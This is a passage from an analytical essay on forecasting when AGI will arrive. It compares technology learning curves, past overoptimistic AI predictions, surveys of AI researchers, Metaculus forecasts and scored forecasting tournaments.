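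### The selection problem

Someone in 1960 predicting the cost of solar power from a similar technology could reasonably have chosen nuclear power, and would have been badly wrong. Anyone who uses solar as the model for AI takes the same risk, as do sceptics who use nuclear power. Both also choose their example already knowing in which direction its forecasts were wrong.

Solar is the only energy technology whose costs clearly fall with experience in every study, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. For wind, hydropower, nuclear power, bioenergy and several others, at least one study's results are consistent with experience having no effect on costs.

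Large data sets reduce this problem but don't remove it. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, among them nuclear power, crude oil and maize, because their costs had not fallen significantly. They judged this from each technology's full history, which a forecaster halfway through could not have seen. Their backtest therefore measures how well a trend predicts the future of technologies that turned out to improve, and it probably understates how often a promising early trend stops. The results held when they removed a random half of the remaining 53, but that doesn't test the effect of excluding the 13.

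The original 66 weren't a fair sample either. Four fifths improved significantly, although Way and colleagues say most technologies don't. Lafond and colleagues explain that the data come largely from published experience curves, and they warn of a "strong sample bias". They suspect the traditional rule of a 20% fall in cost per doubling has the same origin.

Geothermal power, one of the clearest cases of improvement in the backtest, may not have become cheaper at all. In Farmer and Lafond's data its cost falls by 5% a year, and only transistors show stronger statistical evidence of improvement. But the 2026 geothermal study, which covered all 514 plants built since 1950 and found costs for 206 of them, estimated that cost rises by 20% with each doubling of capacity. That estimate is uncertain (its 90% range is 3% to 41%), and the two data sets may not measure the same costs over the same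 years.

A better way to choose a comparison is by features that a forecaster can observe beforehand, such as a long record of improvement or the way a technology is built. AI has a long record of improvement, and the backtest gives some reason to expect that improvement to continue for a while, regardless of what happened to solar.

### Why some designs improve faster

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer a simple theory. A technology consists of components, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and changing one component also affects others. Engineers choose a component, try random new costs for it and the components it affects, and keep the change only if the total cost of those components falls.

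With a single component, the chance that a random new cost is lower than the current one equals the current cost. At a cost of 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and at 0.01, one in a hundred. Each success halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer as cost falls, which produces a curve like Wright's law. If a change affects *d* components, their new costs must all be low at once, which is much less likely. In the long run, cost is then proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(γ*d*), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component.

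| Components affected by each change (γ = 1) | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times as many |

The total number of components makes no difference to the long-run rate of improvement. A machine with a thousand independent parts can improve faster than one with ten parts that all depend on each other. When components improve at different rates, the slowest one eventually makes up most of the cost and limits how fast the whole technology improves. The cost then changes little for long periods while engineers fail to improve that component, and drops suddenly when they succeed.

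Simulations support the formula, but it is harder to apply to a real technology because the answer depends on whether one counts whole systems or individual parts. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) take a more practical approach in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, comparing 12 low-carbon technologies and attributing differences in how fast their costs fall to complexity and customisation, the two features that experts rate in Sievert and colleagues' method. Complex technologies, as a summary from IIT Delhi explains, are very hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, so engineers refine them slowly. A factory can make millions of nearly identical solar panels and use what worked to adjust the next batch, whereas the builders of a nuclear plant may wait ten years to learn from a mistake and then find that the next site has different rules. Malhotra and Schmidt acknowledge that researchers measure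 complexity and customisation in several ways and don't yet understand how those measures differ.

Costs for the same technology can also follow different trends in different places. France in the 1970s and 1980s, and later South Korea, built series of standardised reactors with the same suppliers, and their construction costs stayed level or fell. In the United States, where utilities adapted designs to each site, costs rose. Geothermal plants became cheaper with experience in the United States, helped by large, uniform reservoirs and skills from the oil industry, but became more expensive worldwide.

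### Where AI fits

Much of AI resembles the fast-improving group. Chips are small, standardised products that factories make in huge numbers, and transistors and memory chips are among the fastest-improving technologies on record. Software is even easier to reproduce, because a copy costs almost nothing and works the same everywhere. Researchers can try a new training method on a small model within days and drop it if it fails, so they get many more attempts than a reactor designer does.

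The largest AI projects have more in common with power plants. A developer can afford only a few of its biggest training runs, and some problems may appear only at that size. Data centres need land, permits and electricity, all of which vary from place to place. A change in training can affect everything a model does, so improving one skill may damage another, as happens when *d* is large in McNerney and colleagues' model. Developers may also face a version of the coal miner's problem if they use up the best training data and the easiest ideas first. Firms often have to adapt AI to their own records and procedures, but this affects how widely they deploy AGI more than whether it exists.

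The comparison is therefore strongest for the inputs to AI, such as the price of computing or the cost of running a model of a given ability. These have units and long records, and their trends are the kind that Farmer and Lafond tested. AGI has no such unit, and because it requires competence at nearly all intellectual work, its date depends on the skill that is slowest to improve. If a model improves quickly at nine skills and hardly at all at a tenth, its average score will rise smoothly, but it will not be AGI until researchers solve the tenth.

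## AI predictions that came too early, from 1956 to today's company leaders

Unlike energy modellers, who underestimated solar power, the founders of AI research expected too much of their field, as did later forecasters of driverless cars, automated radiology and AI office workers. These failed predictions are the strongest evidence against the idea that AI forecasts generally place advances later than they happen.

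### The founders

In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed bringing ten researchers to Dartmouth College for two months the next summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave artificial intelligence its name. The four wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves, and they thought "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems". This was more modest than the promise people often remember, which was to build a thinking machine in one summer.

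The plan for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop was too optimistic about collaboration. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalls short visits that only partly overlapped and "no real joint work". He and his colleagues made a more lasting mistake about computers. They accepted that existing machines might be too slow, but thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

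In November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a lecture written with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first AI programs. The lecture, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics valued. It also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) points out that no computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, 40 years after the lecture rather than ten. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

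AI's founders made predictions about goals broader than chess. Muehlhauser (2016) traced these predictions to their original sources and found several to be vaguer than commonly described.

| Year | Who | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | Machines will handle the same range of problems as the human mind | "In a visible future" |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
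| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" (Minsky died in 2016) |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to *Life* magazine | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 |

The 1970 quotation, the most extreme of them, is probably false. Minsky denied it immediately, and the same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the Moon. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon's 1960 sentence was about human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But Simon was distinguishing what machines could do from what it would be profitable to have them do, and his claim about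 what they could do was decades too early.

Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the survey's median at 50 years, whereas all six pre-1980 public predictions it includes were for less than 30. The founders are famous partly because they were bolder than their colleagues. Still, the 59% who expected such machines within 50 years were also wrong, since none existed by 2022.

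At least one member of the founders' generation revised his forecast sensibly. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, which meant 1979. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intellect around 1994, give or take ten years. If the two targets are close enough to compare, his date slipped 15 years in 11. After 11 years without success, the median date would slip by 11 years for a forecaster who assumed a known, constant yearly chance of success, and by more than 15 for one who started with no idea what that chance was.

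### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to study such predictions in bulk. It drew on 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, had collected from literature going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

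Of the 95 predictions, 34 put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Someone who gives AI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always have a median forecast of twenty years away. The cluster of forecasts around twenty years suggests that forecasters learned little about how far away AI was as the decades passed, which is a milder criticism than saying they were biased.

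The study's most quoted finding, that experts predict no differently from laypeople, came from Armstrong and Sotala misreading a spreadsheet column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, regardless of who made it, and five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and laypeople. Armstrong and Sotala both accept the correction. AI Impacts had sorted the predictors by field, and Armstrong then calculated how far away each group thought AI was.

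| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, and people who had chosen to work on AGI gave the earliest dates. They may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed.

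Another of the study's arguments fails because only short predictions could have been proved wrong by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that the 15 predictions already proved wrong looked much like the full set, and inferred that recent predictions probably had the same flaws. But if one person in 1990 had predicted AI in 15 years and another in 50, only the 15-year prediction would have been among the failures, whichever was better reasoned.

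Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the dated predictions in an edited version of the sample came from only three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* reports that people who volunteer public predictions tend to give earlier dates than people surveyed more randomly. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median date of 2037 for the edited data, so more than half of the predictions have yet to come due. The collection is good evidence that forecasters disagreed, but we can't learn much from it about their accuracy.

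### Driverless cars and radiologists

Predictions about specific jobs are easier to check. In October 2016, Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he said more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road "next year for sure". Neither happened on time. Other companies were nearly as optimistic. General Motors spent billions of dollars on its robotaxi business, Cruise, and stopped funding it in 2024.

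Yet Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, and in 2026 it carries paying passengers in several American cities. Forecasters who expected a car to drive itself somewhere by about 2020 were roughly right. Others expected such cars to be everywhere, and they are still wrong because a company has to show that its cars are safe in each new city, win over regulators there and pay for a fleet.

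Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, made a similar prediction about medicine in 2016. He told a Toronto conference that people should "stop training radiologists now" because AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still train radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard of prominent predictions, lists it as a miss.

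Hinton later said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His advice, however, went beyond image analysis. Radiologists also perform procedures and discuss cases with other doctors, so hospitals would still need them if software could read many kinds of scan better than they do. Anyone planning a career around his remark would have been badly misled even if he had been right about the images.

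### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies now make the most widely reported predictions of early AGI. The table also includes Eric Schmidt, who no longer runs Google but is still a prominent investor.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024: AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Missed, or at best partly met |
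| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Schmidt, 2025: world-class AI mathematicians within a year | Mid-2026 | Met, perhaps a few months late |
| Musk, 2025: AI smarter than any human at anything, "next year for sure" if not sooner | End of 2026 | Not met by early December |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI replaces most of software engineers' work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Deadline not yet passed |

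Scoring even recent forecasts requires judgement. AI Forecast Ledger counts Altman's forecast about agents as a miss, though he said only that they "may" arrive, and many firms did try them in 2025. The agents were less useful than he had suggested. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* explains that training models to reason made them much better at maths and coding. People expected the gains to spread to everyday tasks, as they had with earlier training methods, but the new models still couldn't reliably book a flight.

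Amodei's forecast about code was close for his own company but far off for others. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) reports that he later said AI assisted with 70% to 80% of Anthropic's code, while Google put the AI share of its new code at over 30% and Microsoft at 20% to 30%, though these firms don't all count the same thing. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of public forecasts, marks the prediction false and calls lines of code the wrong measure. The newer forecast, which Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* dates to the World Economic Forum in Davos, is bolder because engineers also decide what to build and check that it works.

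Schmidt's forecast is the clearest success. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", but Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled only five forecasts and found one correct, which predicted an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result makes forecasters look less accurate than Todd's analysis does, but AI Forecast Ledger aims to record the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and it counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a complete miss. Todd looks at the length of the delay and finds that events company leaders expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

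Todd's rule can be applied to AGI in more than one way. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI in one to four years. If AGI takes up to three times as long as leaders forecast, it would arrive in one to twelve years, or by 2038 at the latest. If it arrives up to a year later than they forecast, the range would be one to five years, or 2031 at the latest. Six-month forecasts can't show which version is right, because both allow up to 18 months.

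These leaders have obvious reasons to sound optimistic. They need investors to pay for data centres years before the revenue arrives, and researchers are more likely to join a company that seems close to building AGI. They also know things outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models perform and how fast their staff are working. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as informative, since investors lose money if they are wrong, but recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

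Inside knowledge can also mislead forecasters. Amodei's prediction was much more accurate for Anthropic than for the rest of the industry, and AI companies are unusual in being full of people who understand the tools and want to use them. In August 2026, Altman similarly said he had expected GPT-4, released in 2023, to disrupt the software business very quickly and had underestimated the economy's "inertia", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*.

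### Why these predictions were early

Commercial interest can't be the main reason these predictions came too early. Simon and Minsky had no AI products to sell, and the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, who were also early, work for a non-profit group. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

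Slow deployment explains more of the recent errors. Driverless cars, radiology and office agents all depend on customers, regulators or hospital managers changing how they work, whereas the successes in mathematics needed only a correct answer. Slow deployment doesn't explain the founders' mistakes, since Simon's chess prediction could have come true without anyone adopting the program.

The founders lacked a measured trend. Simon admitted in the 1957 lecture that successful examples of his kind of program were "still very few", and he had no series of results showing how quickly such programs were improving. He had a program that could prove some theorems, and from that he set a date for a computer to prove an important new one. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 article in *Fortune* that called this the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step towards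 a practical, intelligent machine. The predictions about Musk's driverless cars and the AI agents of 2025 also fit this description.

A trend isn't enough for a good forecast if it tracks the wrong skill. A forecaster in 2025 could have accurately charted AI's progress in mathematics and still been wrong about its ability to book flights. AGI requires both kinds of skill. Most definitions don't require AGI to be deployed, however, so the delays that held back driverless taxis matter less.

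## Surveys of AI researchers and the Metaculus forecasts, 2016 to 2026

Surveys are a better guide to what the field as a whole expects, because people who volunteer predictions about AI tend to give early dates. The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace has kept the questions almost identical, and AI has since reached some of the milestones they asked about, so some of the forecasts can be checked against what happened.

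### Who answered

Grace and her colleagues send their surveys to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whether or not they have ever said anything about AGI. In 2016 and 2022 they contacted researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 researchers. *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, gives response rates of 21% and 17% for the first two surveys, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives 15% for the third.

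| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median for HLMI | Median for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

When five in six people don't reply, those who do may be unusual. To limit this bias, the team pays respondents, sends many reminders and describes the topic vaguely (in 2023, as "the future of AI progress"). It also looked up details of people who did not reply to the 2023 survey. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to take part, and those who took part expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. Sarma and colleagues worry about the opposite bias, that researchers optimistic about their field may be over-represented. Both biases seem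 minor compared with the problems with the answers themselves. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may have no particular skill at forecasting.

### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues ask half of the respondents for the years by which HLMI will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. They fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers, then average the curves' probabilities for each year.

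Averaging probabilities limits how far one person can pull the result, which averaging dates does not. In 2023 the median respondent thought HLMI would be 50% likely in 20 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to 1,310 years. Averaging probabilities also means that the published median is not the date given by the middle respondent. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 5%, 45% and 100%, the average is 50%, so the published median would be 2047, although two of the three think HLMI by then is less likely than not.

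*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data using different methods. A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, and some of the fits were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Even so, curves that pass exactly through every point produced nearly the same combined forecast. Using the median probability for each year instead of the mean made more difference. The combined forecast then reached low probabilities later and high probabilities earlier. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

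### How the wording changes the date

The raw answers from 2023 differ greatly with the form of the question. These are the median responses:

| Event | Year question: when is it 50% likely? | Probability question: how likely is it within a set period? |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | In 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
| All occupations automatable | In 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

The team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should hold the same views. But people put HLMI twice as far away when they were asked for a probability. The answers about occupations were even less consistent. Someone who thinks an event has a constant chance of happening each year and a 50% chance within 70 years should give it about a 39% chance within 50 years, not 10%.

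The gap between tasks and occupations has appeared in every survey from 2016 to 2023, at 77, 104 and 69 years. Besides confusion with adoption, Grace and colleagues list other possible causes. They told only the people answering about HLMI to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before they asked about all occupations, they had people consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular obstacles may have pushed the dates back. (The largest group of suggested last jobs was in computing and mathematics.)

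Alexander has a simpler explanation. Many respondents had spent their careers on things like computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered when machines would do everything. They made up an answer on the spot, so a small change of wording produced a different one. This seems right to me about the exact dates, but the answers may still contain some information.

Adamczewski pooled the task and occupation answers into a single forecast.

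| 2023 results | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The rerun puts the occupations median at 2110, six years before the published figure. Adamczewski also found that others have reported the HLMI result far more often than the occupations result, so the well-known date of 2047 is the earlier of two answers to what may be the same question. The 2073 date isn't especially authoritative either, because it is a compromise between contradictory answers. Adamczewski would rather nobody quoted a single year.

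The pooled data also show wide disagreement among researchers. The middle half of their estimates for the chance of full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Few seem to realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked people how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

### Thirteen years earlier, and still 2047

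Between 2016 and 2022, the median HLMI forecast moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. In little more than a year after that, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The most likely cause is the events of that period, when OpenAI released ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023), Google and Anthropic released rivals, and governments began to discuss regulating AI.

The larger pool of respondents explains little of the change, since Grace and colleagues found that adding venues had no notable effect on opinion. The question wording also explains little. Asking respondents to supply probabilities led to later dates, but even the people asked this way in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022.

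Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Some of this difference arises because a task expected in six years can't move 13 years closer. Still, researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of what it would do next.

The forecast for HLMI stayed as late as 2047 partly because HLMI requires AI to do every task, and researchers still thought some tasks were distant. They expected it would be 17 years before AI could wire a new house, 19 before it could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 22 before it could prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. They put solving a famous open problem in mathematics 27 years away, in 2050, which is later than their date for HLMI itself. The date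 also depended on how the question was worded. Respondents asked for years put HLMI 17 years away, around 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it around 2057. The published date lies between the two, and nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts.

### Scoring the milestones

In June 2023 Alexander graded the 32 milestone forecasts from 2016. Six milestones had arrived before the researchers' median date and six had failed to arrive by it, roughly the even split that accurate medians should produce. Researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023 and to play poker at World Series level in 2019, and both dates were right. The only result outside their 90% confidence range was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

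The dates in Alexander's table show that the researchers predicted the overall pace of progress well but the order badly. They had expected AI to reach 11 of the 32 milestones by 2023. It had reached 11 by then, but only five were among those they had expected. AI was ahead of schedule at writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions, and behind at folding laundry, telephone banking and several video games.

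Alexander came to distrust the result after grading the 2022 survey by the same method. Nine milestones had come earlier than forecast and none later, and researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. The program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but researchers in 2022 expected this in 2027. Researchers also misjudged milestones that could not be dismissed as trick questions. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, and researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

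Alexander suspects that researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. If a fairly hard task always seems about six years away, people asked in 2016 will say 2022 and people asked in 2022 will say 2028. If AI does the task in 2023, the first group will look much more accurate than the second, though both used the same rule. The data partly support this. The typical milestone date moved three years later over the six years between the two surveys. It would have moved six years later if researchers had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates.

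Alexander also admits that deciding when AI first achieved something is subjective, and the 2016 answers contain the usual contradictions. For one image-sorting task, researchers asked to name a year gave AI an even chance of success by 2020, while those asked for a probability gave it an even chance by 2026. The score of six against six is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers forecast well. The nine misses of 2022 are better evidence that forecasts run late, but five of them came from a single product.

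### The mathematics forecast

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Todd highlights its finding that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium problems.

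AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in the month the report came out. The problem is whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's internal Claude models on 20 November 2026. The first solution took 21 months, when researchers had in effect forecast 29 years.

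On its own, the 28-year error could be bad luck. Someone with a median of 2054 and a constant yearly chance would have given AI about a 4% chance of succeeding by September 2026, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen. But another mathematical milestone also arrived very early. In 2016 researchers expected AI to prove theorems fit for top journals in 2066, and in 2023 they expected it in 2045. According to Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, language models could produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour by October 2026. The same advance caused both misses, so they aren't independent, but together they still make it hard to attribute the error to bad luck.

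Other forecasters did only somewhat better. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) records that its experts gave a 60% chance by 2040, but to the easier event that AI would either solve such a problem or help to solve it.

Researchers had ranked open problems in mathematics among the most distant tasks on their list. If they predicted a late date for HLMI because they thought mathematics was hard, they should now bring that date forward. But their mistake about mathematics also shows that they are poor at judging which tasks are hard, and HLMI can't arrive until AI can do the hardest one. In 2022 they expected AI to beat people at Angry Birds before it reached any other milestone, but it still hadn't done so a year later. Alexander estimates that the correlation between the order they predicted and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

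Alexander argued in 2023 against correcting forecasts like these for a supposed bias. He wrote that people on both sides see the other side's bias but not their own, and that forecasters have usually tried to allow for bias already. His warning is fair for HLMI forecasts, because nobody can yet measure their bias. It applies less to forecasts about mathematics, because their error is now known and ignoring it would mean ignoring evidence.

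### The Metaculus series

Unlike a survey, Metaculus lets users revise their forecasts whenever they like and scores them once the answer is known. It combines their forecasts, giving more weight to people who have been right before. Its two most popular AI questions are about when someone will announce a single system that meets a list of requirements.

| | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
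| Knowledge and reasoning | Pass the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and interpret ambiguous sentences | Answer expert-level questions on any subject |
| Practical skill | Play video games | Pass programming interviews and assemble a model from a kit |
| Both questions | Pass a Turing test (hold a conversation that judges can't tell from a human's) and explain its choices | The same |

Both targets are easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Metaculus users expected AI to beat people at everything one to five years after it met those targets.

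The median for the easier question began at 2055 in 2020 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 that year. It then rose by about 15 years, and Alexander could find no reason for the rise. In April 2022 it fell steeply again, to around 2030. Most users who commented on the fall credited Google's language model PaLM, which had become more capable simply because Google trained it with more computing power. A month later DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, write captions and stack blocks with a robot arm. ChatGPT and GPT-4 impressed the public far more but hardly affected the forecast.

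The revision test uses probabilities, so the median dates have to be converted. The probabilities in the last column below are based on the assumption that AI has the same chance of meeting the requirements in every year.

| Time | Median | Implied chance by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2055 | 27% |
| Mid-2020, after GPT-3 | 2033 | 56% |
| Early 2021 | About 2048 | 32% |
| Mid-2022, after PaLM and Gato | About 2030 | 69% |

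A forecaster who uses all available information can still make large revisions, but shouldn't keep reversing them. If the starting probability is *p*, the squares of all later changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known. The starting probability here was 27%, which gives 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.20. The three changes in the table already add up to 0.28 (0.29² + 0.24² + 0.37²), and the question has years left to run. The community was also no closer to certainty at 69% than it had been at 27%.

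This suggests that users overreacted to news, but one series can't prove it. A sound forecaster will sometimes exceed the average, and the real Metaculus forecasts don't have exactly the shape assumed here. The passage of time explains only about a year of the 15-year rise.

The fall in 2022 is harder to defend. One user wrote that the new results, though predictable, "still remove uncertainty", but expected results can justify only a limited change. For good news to raise a probability from 32% to 69%, forecasters must have given that news at most a 46% chance (0.32 ÷ 0.69), since otherwise their earlier figure should have been higher. Kokotajlo, who revised his own forecast that spring, gave a more believable explanation. He said that striking events make people rethink their timelines, so they often change their minds because of arguments they could have considered before.

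Metaculus users have some track record on shorter-term AI questions. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared 1,373 of the site's yes-or-no forecasts with a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened before. The site's forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. Users may be worse at forecasting AI, or the AI questions may be harder.

In 2022, Metaculus users expected AI to meet both sets of requirements by the early 2030s and to beat people at everything within another five years, while the AI researchers forecast HLMI for 2060. A year later, the researchers moved their forecast to 2047, closing roughly half of the gap between the two groups.

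## Forecasting tournaments scored against AI progress, 2021 to 2026

Grace and her colleagues pay researchers for answering their surveys, whether or not the answers prove correct. Tournament organisers choose questions with clear deadlines, score the forecasts afterwards and usually reward the most accurate forecasters. Sarma and colleagues cite IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, which sponsored a tournament from 2011 to 2015 and found people who forecast much better than the rest. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the tournament's top 2% in at least one year. They had proved themselves mainly on geopolitics, so nobody knew whether they would be good at forecasting AI.

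Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found only weak and inconclusive evidence of bias. Forecasts that put AI progress much too late start with a contest that opened the following month.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score that any AI model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $20 per person per question.

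Two of the benchmarks were for language models. MATH contains problems from competitions for strong high-school students, and the best model of the time solved 6.9% of them. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from school to professional level. GPT-3 had scored 44% on it, compared with 25% for guessing. Of the other two, one tests whether a model can recognise what happens in a video, and the other tests whether it can classify images altered to fool it.

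| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025. They had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass even 20% by June 2022, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog that the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra writes for. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress.

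The forecasters may have been careless because the prizes were small, or unable to express their uncertainty because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Steinhardt could check this because he had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, around $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without such limits. AI's score in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

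The first year's MATH result also depended partly on timing. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3%, and Google published that result on the day of the deadline. If Google had published one day later, the previous record of about 7% would have stood, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Scoring on a single date can make a forecast that runs late look early, particularly when progress comes in jumps, so the second year is a better test.

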